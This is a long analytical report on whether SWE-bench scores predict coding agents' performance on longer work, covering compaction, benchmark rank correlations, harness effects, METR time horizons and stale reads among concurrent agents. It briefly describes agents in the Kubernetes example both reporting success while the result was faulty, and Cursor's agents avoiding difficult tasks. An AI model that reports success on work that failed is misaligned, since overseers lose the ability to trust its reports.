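Wang and colleagues found that success held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on websites and later on operating systems and databases. Success would follow a different pattern if every added stage had the same independent chance of success. At 90% per stage, for example, it would fall from 90% to 81%, then 73%, then 66%, with the biggest drop first.

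A sudden drop suggests that constant, independent errors aren't the only cause, but it doesn't show what else is. The added stages may have been harder than the original ones, and the researchers didn't test them separately. The published curves also cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best models.

Wang and colleagues had a language model read the failed runs and label the causes. They conclude that planning mistakes and memory problems dominate as tasks get longer. In one of their database examples, an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table and then bases all its later analysis on that table. The language model's labels agreed well with a human's on 40 runs. But a label can't show that the agent would have succeeded without the mistake, because the agent might have failed anyway for another reason.

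### Does a long history do harm by itself?

When a conversation nears the limit of the model's context window, the harness may replace it with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary may leave out something important.

In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 graded runs that used compaction in a harness called Terminus 2 passed, compared with 8.9% of runs without it. If each of those 71 runs had also had an 8.9% chance of passing, we would expect about six to pass, and the chance of none passing would be less than 1%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

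Compaction may not have caused the failures. A harness summarises a conversation when it gets long, and conversations often get long because the agent is stuck. The seven models that ran in Terminus 2 also had very different context limits, from about 197,000 to one million tokens (a token averages about three-quarters of a word). Models with smaller limits would need compaction sooner, and they may also be weaker. It is also unclear whether the 8.9% covers only runs in the same harness. To find the cause, researchers would have to take similar runs at the same point, compact some of them at random and let the others continue without compaction.

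The same doubt applies to other signs of trouble in SWE-Marathon. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. Runs where the agent repeated a command many times in a row also did worse, and one agent repeated a command 877 times. Repetition might cause failure by wasting time, or an agent might repeat itself because it has already failed to find another approach.

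SWE-bench provides little evidence about very long histories because its tasks rarely produce them. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran several models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that conversations generally stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Longer conversations failed more often, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the length caused the failures or harder bugs caused both.

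In another test, the models were given the necessary files in a single 64,000-token prompt and had to write a fix in one go. GPT-5-nano, which had solved 31% of the tasks as an agent, solved none. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%. The length of the prompt is one possible reason. Another is that the models had to write a correctly formatted patch without running any code, and many of their patches had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. Both models are also small.

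Compaction did little harm when researchers imposed it deliberately. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks, with and without compaction. Claude's scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT's by −3.3 to +4.4, depending on the benchmark and how often the harness compacted the conversation.

In the most extreme version, the agent took one action, updated a written summary and started a new conversation. The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

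| Model and benchmark | Score with full history | Score with one action per conversation | Median longest context, full history | Median longest context, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% | 32,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% | 27,000 tokens | 9,000 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% | 18,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens |
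| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% | 17,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |

This is better evidence about cause than the SWE-Marathon figures, because Belcak and colleagues ran the same tasks with full and summarised histories. It shows that summarising the history needn't ruin an agent's work. But half of the full-history runs never exceeded about 32,000 tokens, so there was little history to lose. An agent that works for ten hours may have to summarise its own summaries, and Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that each round can lose more information. They suggest keeping the full record in a file that the agent can search, which would help as long as the agent detects when it needs to look something up.

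### When can stage results predict a whole job?

Multiplying the success rates of each stage should work best when the stages are known in advance, rarely affect each other and have reliable checks. Suppose a company wants ten separate bugs fixed in unrelated parts of its software. If its agent fixes bugs like these 80% of the time, the chance that it fixes all ten is about 11%. The company would need to measure that 80% on its own code, with its own harness and time limits, because a SWE-bench score is an average over other people's projects.

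If somebody reviews and corrects each fix before the agent starts the next, one failed fix no longer makes the whole job fail. The company can then expect about two of the ten fixes to need correction, which is probably more useful to know than the 11%.

The product is much less useful for a job like building a chat service from a short description. The agent chooses the stages itself, its early decisions change how difficult later stages are, and it may go back and redo stages. For such jobs, Peng and colleagues propose a simulation that includes different paths, retries and recovery. Researchers would need to know how often the agent succeeds from faulty states as well as correct ones, and it may be easier to run the whole job a few times. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

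The residual helps a company decide what to change when an agent fails at a job. If the residual is near zero, the obvious remedy is to make the agent better at the individual stages. If it is large and positive, repairing the code between stages or clearing the history may help more, and the company can test each separately. A company that only wants to know whether the agent can do the job doesn't need the residual, because running the job is enough.

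Peng and colleagues found no study that carries out their full procedure, and none appears to exist yet. ChainSWE comes close because it already has reference states and continuous runs. Researchers could extend it by running each bug many times from the reference state, predicting each chain's success rate before the continuous runs, and then repairing the code or clearing the conversation to see which reduces the gap between predicted and actual success. Peng and colleagues say their case for the residual would be much weaker if researchers could learn nothing from it beyond what existing comparisons of reset and continuous work already show.

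## Do models that lead on SWE-bench also lead on longer and messier work?

SWE-bench scores might predict which of two agents will finish long jobs more often, even if they greatly overstate how often either agent will finish them.

Suppose three models fix 90%, 80% and 70% of single bugs. If a job requires fixing ten such bugs, and success on each is independent, the models complete 35%, 11% and 3% of the jobs. The success rates are much lower, but the models rank in the same order.

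Models can rank differently on long work than on SWE-bench if long work needs a skill that SWE-bench hardly tests and the models differ in that skill. One such skill may be finding a good way to check a large piece of work. In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues compared runs that passed a step with runs that failed it. On a task to build software for encrypted connections, a passing run by Claude Opus 5.5 set up an independent test suite and fixed the bugs it exposed, while a failing run by Gemini 4 Argon tested its program only against one existing implementation. An agent fixing a single reported bug has less need for an outside check like this, because the issue usually describes what is going wrong.

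### Comparing the order of eight models

Few models have comparable scores on both SWE-bench and benchmarks of longer, messier work. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, lists 88 entries on its *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026), but it has stopped running the benchmark on new releases because scores are so close to the maximum. Only one of the nine models in Multi-step SWE, Qwen 3.8 Max, is on the list.

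There is more overlap with SWE-Marathon-Ext, a benchmark from Mercor (2026), which supplies expert-made data to AI developers. Its 12 tasks are each based on a commercial product and contain one especially hard requirement. In the Google Docs task, all copies of a document must end up the same when several people edit it at once. In the Shopify task, a checkout must go through completely or not at all.

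| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Rank | SWE-Marathon-Ext | Rank | Difference in rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 1 | 74% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | 2 | 28% | 7 | 5 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 3 | 65% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 86.6% | 4 | 67% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.8% | 5 | 27% | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 6 | 73% | 2 | 4 | 16 |
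| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.8% | 7.5 | 42% | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 7.5 | 34% | 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation expresses how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models and a difference in rank of d for each, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 60.5, so the correlation is 1 − 363/504, or 0.28. (The two Gemini models share a rank, which calls for a small correction, but the result is still 0.28.)

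That is a weak correlation, and eight models are too few to measure it well. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Removing just one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, raises the correlation to 0.56.

Luna is still the model that should worry a buyer, because GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on Mercor's longer tasks was more than two and a half times as high. In Vals AI's tests, Luna scored only 3.2 points lower than Sol and cost 4 cents per task, compared with $1.15 for Sol, so it looks like a bargain on those results alone.

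The harnesses may explain some of the disagreement. Vals AI ran all eight models in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a command line. Mercor ran its own tests, and any different tools or settings could have helped some models more than others.

For the eight models, scores on the longest tasks in SWE-bench Verified predict performance on long work no better than scores on the whole benchmark. Vals AI also gives scores for the 42 tasks that developers thought would take between one and four hours. Ranking the models by those scores gives a correlation of 0.23, slightly lower than for the whole benchmark, though scores based on only 42 tasks are less precise.

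DeepSWE provides a comparison with the same harness. It has 113 feature requests written for the benchmark, and their instructions are brief, but their solutions are about five and a half times as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%. On Vals AI's list, the order of the first two is reversed, with Opus 4.8 six points ahead of GPT-5.5. Reasoning settings may have contributed to the reversal, since GPT-5.5 ran at a very high setting on DeepSWE and Vals AI generally uses the default.

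Gemini 3 Flash came last of the three models on both benchmarks. It trailed GPT-5.5 by less than eight points on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 75.0%, but by 65 points on DeepSWE. A buyer who saw only the SWE-bench scores could have identified the weakest model but not predicted how far behind it would be on DeepSWE.

### Why scores near the maximum are hard to rank

A benchmark score is partly luck, because a different set of 500 similar tasks would give a slightly different result. At a score of 70%, this random error is typically about two points. At 95%, it falls to about one point, but the differences between models shrink even more, because no model can score above 100%.

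Suppose that ability on short repairs and ability on long jobs have a true correlation of 0.9, and that random error causes 20% of the variation in scores on the long benchmark. Suppose also that the models' true SWE-bench scores differ from their average by 10 points in a typical case (their standard deviation), with a random error of two points. True differences then account for 100/(100 + 4), or 96%, of the variation in SWE-bench scores. The correlation we would expect to observe is

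0.9 × √(0.96 × 0.80) = 0.79

Now take a group of models near the maximum, whose true scores typically differ by one point, with a random error of one point. True differences account for only half of the variation, and the expected correlation falls to

0.9 × √(0.50 × 0.80) = 0.57

In this example, the two abilities are as closely related as before. The benchmark has just become worse at telling the models apart.

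The seven best entries on Vals AI's list score between 95.0% and 97.0%, a difference of ten tasks out of 500. Even lower down, the order differs between leaderboards. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was about a percentage point ahead of its successor, Opus 4.6, on SWE-bench's own leaderboard, but Vals AI has Opus 4.6 ahead by 1.8 points. A team that used either list to choose between the two models would be relying largely on chance.

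Faulty tasks make the top of the list even less informative. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5, which leads Vals AI's list, solved 485, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. At this level, a model may gain an extra point by guessing or remembering unstated requirements rather than by being better at fixing software.

Scores on benchmarks of long tasks, by contrast, are often close to zero, and these benchmarks contain few tasks. In Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 finished less than a point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, and its 95% interval lies entirely inside Fable's. The study doesn't establish which model is better overall, so it can't be used to test whether SWE-bench scores predict that.

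### The harness can change the order

A model's rank also depends on the harness it ran in. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a harness called Factory. That difference amounts to 18 places on the list. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 2.8 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Simple harnesses aren't always better. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, another command-line harness. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4.

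On long tasks, the harness can greatly change how much work the agent does. Desai and colleagues report that in SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. More tokens needn't mean better work, since most of them are earlier conversation that the harness resends to the model at every step. Still, runs that differ twelvefold in token use are hardly the same test of a model. The best result, a 26% success rate according to ZenML, therefore applies to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code rather than to the model in general.

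Multi-step SWE has the same limitation, because it ran the Claude models in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex, Grok in Grok Build and Gemini in mini-SWE-agent. A team that will use a model in Codex therefore learns most from that model's scores in Codex, even if they are lower than its scores in other tools.

### Is there a general ability behind the scores?

If a single general ability determined how well models did on every task, any good benchmark, including SWE-bench, would rank them in roughly the right order. Quite a lot of evidence supports something like this. Epoch AI found that scores on different benchmarks correlate well, even across subjects, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too. This correlation is why it makes sense for Epoch to combine many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

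Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern that it called "Claudiness". Claude models tended to be better at agentic tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision, than their general ability would suggest. Models with similar general ability can therefore have different strengths.

The results of Multi-step SWE fit this picture. Speeding up libraries and moving old applications to newer technology are different kinds of work, but the nine models' rankings on the two have a correlation of about 0.78. GPT-6 Astra is one exception. It ranked sixth at speeding up libraries, where it solved 5.6% of the tasks against 45.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, but the two models tied at 17.3% on moving applications.

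Correlations like these depend heavily on the choice of models. Scores on Vals AI's list range from 7.8% to 97.0%, and almost any coding test would rank the models at the two ends correctly. Newer models also tend to be better at most things, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate highly across models released over several years. Buyers usually choose among a few recent models with similar scores, whose general ability varies less and whose particular strengths matter more.

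In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a workshop paper at the AI conference NeurIPS 2025, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues looked for short tests that could replace expensive long ones. They designed simple tests of abilities that they thought long work depends on, such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

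This is evidence that performance on a short test can partly predict performance on a more complicated one. One of the short tests takes only about ten steps, while many of the tests it correlates with take hundreds. But in the 0.95 result, SWE-bench is the long task that the researchers wanted to predict, so the result doesn't show whether SWE-bench predicts performance on work that lasts for days.

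The figure is also likely to be somewhat too high, because Brown and colleagues tried several tests, and the strongest of several correlations is usually partly due to luck. Their model correctly predicted SWE-bench scores, but with large margins of error. They call their results preliminary and want to test more models on more tasks.

### Can SWE-bench show how fast agents are improving?

A benchmark might rank models correctly and still misrepresent how fast they are improving. To check this, Kwa and colleagues at METR calculated time horizons in 2025 from both SWE-bench Verified and METR's own tasks, then measured how quickly the 50% horizon was doubling on each. For SWE-bench, they used developers' estimates of how long each task would take.

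The time horizon grew exponentially on both sets of tasks. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019 on METR's tasks, while its doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was under three months. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 11 and the faster one by more than 250.

Kwa and colleagues think SWE-bench makes the horizon appear to grow too fast because developers underestimated the time needed for easy tasks more than for hard ones. If a model succeeds half the time on bugs labelled as five minutes' work, and a year later a newer model does so on bugs labelled as an hour's work, the horizon seems to have grown twelvefold, doubling every 102 days. But if the "five-minute" bugs really took people 20 minutes, the horizon has only tripled, doubling every 230 days. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. The four "under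 15 minutes" tasks that METR's engineers timed offer some support for this explanation.

The two figures also cover different periods. SWE-bench has only existed since 2023, and progress has been faster since then. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time on its own tasks at about 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. Part of the original gap between seven months and three may therefore come from comparing a long period with a recent one.

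These newer figures also have problems. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks weren't long enough. The best models are nearing the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, much as they did with SWE-bench.

Scores in percentage points can also understate progress. In METR's January figures, the 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% without a custom harness, and Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% in Vals AI's tests. The comparison is rough because the harnesses differ, but the score rose by about 14 points while the horizon grew more than fivefold. Predicting the growth in horizon from the gain in score would have required knowing how difficulty rises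 with task length.

An agent's horizon, even when measured well, depends on whose working time is used. On METR's internal issues, agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Outside contractors took much longer on these issues, and the agents' performance roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict. A company whose staff know their software well should therefore expect an agent's horizon to be shorter when measured against the staff's own time.

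### A benchmark made from developers' own requests

Meta has built a benchmark called Harvest from the work its developers give to an AI assistant. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta turned conversations with the assistant into the benchmark's 132 tasks.

They started with tens of thousands of code changes that such conversations had produced and Meta had accepted into its codebase. They kept only those that a developer had obtained with a single request. They then removed each change from the current code and looked for tests that failed without it. A language model discarded requests that tests couldn't assess and tests unrelated to the change. Its decisions matched those of two of the researchers for 87% of requests and 86% of tests.

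At test time, an agent gets the developer's exact words and has to make the same change. The requests are informal. In one, the developer begins "the power search filter is not working properly", then asks the agent to make it work the same way as another file. Many requests use internal names that only someone at Meta would know. Nearly half the tasks are in Hack, a programming language developed at Meta, and 19% are in Python, the only language in SWE-bench. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new features are more common than bug fixes.

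Five models tried every task three times. Their scores on Harvest can be set beside Vals AI's results for the same models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | Clearly below the top three |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 42.9% |

The figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini come from a summary of the paper, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*

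SWE-bench predicts the ranking on Harvest well. Both benchmarks put three models almost level at the top, followed by Sonnet and then Haiku. Success rates are about 20 points lower on Harvest, so a team that expected 78% would be disappointed, but it would have chosen a good model. The rank correlation is 0.76 rather than 1 only because the top three are in a different order, and their scores are too close to rank on either benchmark. Jha and colleagues advise against choosing between those three by their scores.

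Harvest's tasks are messier than SWE-bench's but not much longer. The median change has 39 lines and affects two files. The selection also favours requests that an agent can manage, because every task comes from a conversation in which one request was enough and the developer kept code that the assistant had written. So the study gives some reason to trust SWE-bench's broad ranking on short, informal requests in unfamiliar code, but not on long jobs, where the comparison with Mercor's benchmark was much less encouraging.

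Jha and colleagues also compared a basic harness with an advanced one that had about three times as many tools, including better ways to find code and check for errors. The agent consistently solved more tasks with the advanced harness. File searches made up 31% of its actions with the basic harness and 13% with the advanced one.

They then gave the agents context files, which are notes in which developers explain their part of the codebase. With the basic harness, the files raised the success rate by 6.4 points but made runs about 32% slower. With the advanced harness, they didn't help and may have slightly hurt performance, probably because the agent could already find the information.

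The context files added 6.4 points, which is more than the gap between the top three models but much less than the 15.3 points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The conclusion in the Research-Driven Engineering Leadership summary, that a better harness did more than a better model, is therefore too strong. A team already using one of the best models probably has more to gain from improving its harness than from switching to another top model, though a team using a much weaker model may gain more from switching to a better one.

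### What happens when developers use AI?

Companies often care more about how much time an agent saves their staff than about what it can do alone. METR tested whether AI saves developers time in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of about five years. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

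Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the leading models on SWE-bench at the time, so a high score didn't guarantee that a model would save experienced developers time. But the trial compared working with and without AI, not one model with another, so it doesn't show that the benchmark ranked models wrongly. It also measured people using AI, who have to write requests, wait, and read and correct the results. An agent working alone might be slower or less reliable than a developer and still save the company money, or it might finish quickly and leave someone else to find its mistakes.

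METR began a larger trial with newer tools later in 2025 and published the results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and an estimated 4% less for newly recruited developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

The real savings may well be larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so leaving them out would make it look less useful. METR considers the results weak evidence about the size of the effect and has decided to change the experiment's design.

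## What happens to shared information when several agents work for hours?

The agents compared so far worked alone or with one person. When several agents share a project, an agent can do its own part well and still get the wrong result because it relies on a stale read, which is information that another agent has changed since the first agent read it.

Stale reads, in which an agent relies on information that another agent has since changed, can't happen in SWE-bench because each agent works alone. When agents share information, the risk depends partly on the read-to-write gap, which is the time between when an agent reads something and when it saves work based on it. An agent fixing a small bug may read a file and save its edit within a minute, but one that works for hours may still be relying on something it read at the start.

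### A migration for the wrong database

*S-Bus* (Khan, preprint, May 2026) describes a server of the same name that stores the information agents share. It gives a hypothetical example in which four agents work on a bug in Django. One works on the code that builds database queries, one writes a migration (a script that changes an existing database), one writes tests, and one reviews the work. All four can read a shared description of the database schema.

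The migration agent and the test agent both read version 3 of the schema, which is for the database program PostgreSQL. The query agent then switches the project to SQLite and saves the schema as version 4. The other two agents don't notice and finish their work for PostgreSQL. The migration and the tests each make sense, and no error appears, but both are for the wrong database.

In a hypothetical example, Khan ran four agents on the same bug. They made 60 attempts to save, and the server rejected none of them.

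Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a similar failure on a live Kubernetes system. They told one agent to find and repair every service running a faulty version. They told another to prepare a trial release of one of those services by copying its current version. The release agent copied the faulty version about two seconds before the other agent repaired the service. The repair agent had listed the services before the copy existed, so it didn't repair the copy. Both agents reported success, but the trial release still contained the fault. If either agent had finished before the other started, the trial release would have ended up without the fault.

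The two agents never changed the same thing, so giving each agent its own files wouldn't have prevented this. Merging separate copies of the work wouldn't reliably catch such problems either. Tools such as Git report a conflict when two people edit the same lines, but the migration and the schema are in different files.

### Checking for changes before saving

Database designers have used a technique called optimistic concurrency control since the early 1980s. Everyone works at the same time, and the system looks for conflicts only when someone saves. In the schema example, S-Bus would work like this:

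1. The migration agent fetches the schema, and the server records that this agent has read version 3.
2. The agent writes the migration and tries to save it. The server compares the recorded version with the current one, which is now 4.
3. The versions differ, so the server rejects the save and reports that the agent's information is out of date.
4. The agent fetches the schema again, rewrites the migration for SQLite and tries to save it again.

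If the versions had matched, the server would have accepted the migration and increased its version number by one. The server blocks other saves during the comparison, so nothing can change between the check and the save.

The main alternative is a lock, which stops other agents from using an item until one agent has finished with it. Cursor, the company behind the code editor, tried locks in long runs with many agents. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting, and some failed while still holding a lock. Cursor found optimistic control "simpler and more robust", but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In a follow-up post, Cursor wrote that optimistic control reduced the overhead but "didn't eliminate confusion". These are Cursor's impressions of its own system, and they don't include a measured rate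 of stale reads.

In Khan's experiment, four agents planned a data system together. Each wrote the plan for one component but read the plans for all four. 590 of 639 saves (92%) relied on at least one outdated version, compared with none of 638 when a check rejected such saves. With the check, each trial had about 15 rejected saves for 16 successful ones, so on average agents had to do almost every piece of work twice.

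### What the check misses

The server can compare versions only if it has a record of what the agent has read. But an agent can also use information already in its conversation without fetching it again. In Khan's tests on tasks derived from SWE-bench, only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared items were to items fetched in the same step.

This figure understates how well the check works, because the server also keeps a record of earlier steps. If an agent reads the schema at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the server can still compare the version from step 5 with the current one. Over the whole session, the record covered 99.8% of the items that agents reported using. But agents often listed items they hadn't needed, and a human reviewer disagreed with about half of the reported uses in a sample. The 99.8% may therefore be a poor measure of how much of the information that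 shaped the work was on record. Khan's adjusted estimate is below 70%.

An agent can have an up-to-date record and still reason from old information. In another experiment, Khan had one agent stop fetching the shared item after step 5 and work from the text it had received at the start. The agent submitted its work with the item's current version number, so the server accepted the work. A long-running agent could have the same problem if it fetched the new schema but kept following a plan based on the old one.

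The agent may also get the version number wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared a check that used the number the model gave with one that used the number the software had recorded. The first let unsafe changes through in 4.9% of decisions, sometimes because a wrong number happened to match the new version, while the second let none through. The models were small, and some copied the number reliably, so this problem may rarely affect the leading coding agents. It's also easy to avoid by having the harness record the number.

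Some stale reads are never checked. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that read a support ticket and passed it to another agent without saving anything, so the system had nothing to check at that point. The ticket then changed. The trial release in Kubernetes shows another gap in the method. A check when the agent made its copy would have passed, because the repair hadn't happened yet. The system would have had to check again at the end of the whole job.

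### An untested assumption about long work

Khan suggests (Remark 5) that agents usually read shared information shortly before they save work that depends on it. If so, other agents have little time to change the information, and a rejected save wastes little work. In 959 trials, agents always read and saved within the same step.

Khan attributes the 100% rate to the way the harness structured these SWE-bench-style tasks. Khan also warns (threat to validity IT3) that runs of several hours with changing plans may have longer gaps, which would make the check less effective, and says that this has yet to be measured.

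Khan's experiments were much shorter than the hours of work considered here. Khan calculates that the information in an agent's conversation was at most about 81 seconds out of date in a session. The agents also mostly wrote plans in English instead of working code. Khan chose SWE-bench partly because its tasks come with tests, but doesn't describe running them. An agent working on real software might read the schema, write a migration, wait twenty minutes for the tests and then spend another hour fixing any failures, which the harness in these trials didn't allow.

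Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models might reread shared information more often, or remember more and reread less, so the 26.1% may not apply to them.

### Separate items and one shared item

Khan also tested whether the check improves the finished work. In one experiment, each of four agents wrote to its own item and could read the other agents' items. In another, all four wrote to the same item.

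| Arrangement | Trials | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate item for each agent | 600 | 100% coherent | 100% coherent |
| One item shared by all four | 180 | 100% contradictory | 85.6% contradictory |

The check made results slightly worse when the agents shared an item. In one task, they adjusted an investment portfolio, and one agent might set the proportion of shares at 65% and the next at 60%. Without the check, agents overwrote each other and only a quarter of the saves survived. With it, rejected agents tried again until just over half of their contributions were in the document, including ones that contradicted each other. The check can make an agent fetch the latest version, but it can't resolve disagreements between agents.

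The perfect results for separate items are hard to interpret. Perhaps outdated information did no harm because the agents' tasks hardly depended on each other. But GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the results were coherent, and Khan hasn't compared these judgments with those of people. A migration written for PostgreSQL can look sensible and still fail on SQLite. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents with separate items can safely ignore changes, and in the failed trial release they clearly couldn't.

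### How a longer gap affects retries

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the length of the gap could matter. Suppose the schema changes at random, once every 50 minutes on average. The chance that it changes during a gap of g minutes is

P(stale) = 1 − e^(−g/50)

If the server rejects the agent's work, the agent starts again and takes just as long. On average it needs 1/(1 − P(stale)) attempts.

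| Read-to-write gap | Chance of a stale read | Average attempts | Average time until the save succeeds | Chance that five attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4% | 1.04 | 2 minutes | Almost zero |
| 10 minutes | 18% | 1.2 | 12 minutes | 0.02% |
| 30 minutes | 45% | 1.8 | 55 minutes | 2% |
| 60 minutes | 70% | 3.3 | 3 hours 19 minutes | 17% |

The gap in the last row is 30 times as long as in the first, but the average time until the save succeeds is almost 100 times as long. With a 60-minute gap, an agent would need up to nine attempts, or nine hours, to have a 95% chance of saving its work. The default limit in S-Bus is five attempts.

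Agents also tend to read widely, for example by searching a whole codebase for a word. If an agent's work depended on ten items that each changed independently every 50 minutes, even a two-minute gap between reading and saving would cause the save to be rejected 33% of the time. With a 60-minute gap, almost every save would be rejected.

Real retries could take less effort, because an agent might need to change only a few lines of its earlier work. But retries could also be more frequent if changes come in bursts, and Khan warns that agents may then need at least twice as many attempts as a calculation like this gives.

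The calculation also assumes that the shared information changes at a fixed rate. That makes sense if people or outside systems make the changes, but when the agents make them, slower work also makes changes less frequent. If eight agents each read the shared information, work for a while and save once, roughly seven other saves will happen during each agent's work, whether it takes two minutes or an hour.

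*AGAR* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In its experiments, language-model workers propose improvements to programs in a shared collection, typically taking several minutes per proposal. During that time, the collection received an average of about 0.88 updates for each other worker, or about six updates with eight workers. These workers weren't editing one codebase, but the same reasoning helps explain how Khan's four planning agents, which were all reading and saving at once, could have outdated information 92% of the time in very short trials.

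The risk of conflict depends on how the gap between an agent reading shared information and acting on it compares with the time between other agents' changes. Information can go stale during a short gap if the others make changes often, and a longer gap needn't produce more conflicts if they have slowed down too. Longer work does leave an agent with more to redo each time a change is rejected.

### How long is the gap in practice?

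Published measurements of the read-to-write gap in runs lasting hours are hard to find. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) notes that its SWE-bench records lack clock times, so the gap can't be calculated from them. It instead timed five short debugging runs and found a median of 1.53 seconds between actions. The longest wait, for a slow set of tests, was about 16 seconds.

This shows how quickly an agent acts, but an agent that acts every two seconds can still rely on something it read three hours ago. A harness could easily record the time of every read and save. It's harder to establish which read a piece of work depends on, especially since the agents in Khan's study were unreliable when asked.

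### Warning agents instead of rejecting their work

Lyu and colleagues compared several ways of coordinating agents on ten pairs of office and server-management tasks that they designed to conflict. They ran each pair ten times with each method.

| Method | Trial-release example | Average speed, all ten pairs | Average token use, all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds, correct | 1× | 1× |
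| No coordination | 31.8 seconds, wrong | About 1.5× | About 1× |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds, correct | 1.04× | Higher |
| Check, reject and retry | 63.7 seconds, correct | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| Notify and repair | 32.8 seconds, correct | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Rejecting and retrying was slower than letting the agents take turns. In the trial-release example, it threw away about 32 seconds of work even though only one detail was wrong. The uncoordinated agents were fast but got the right result in only 13% of trials overall.

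In the last method, which Lyu and colleagues propose, the system tells an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. In the example, the release agent simply replaced the faulty version in its copy. The system also sets an order of priority at the start so that two agents don't keep undoing each other's changes.

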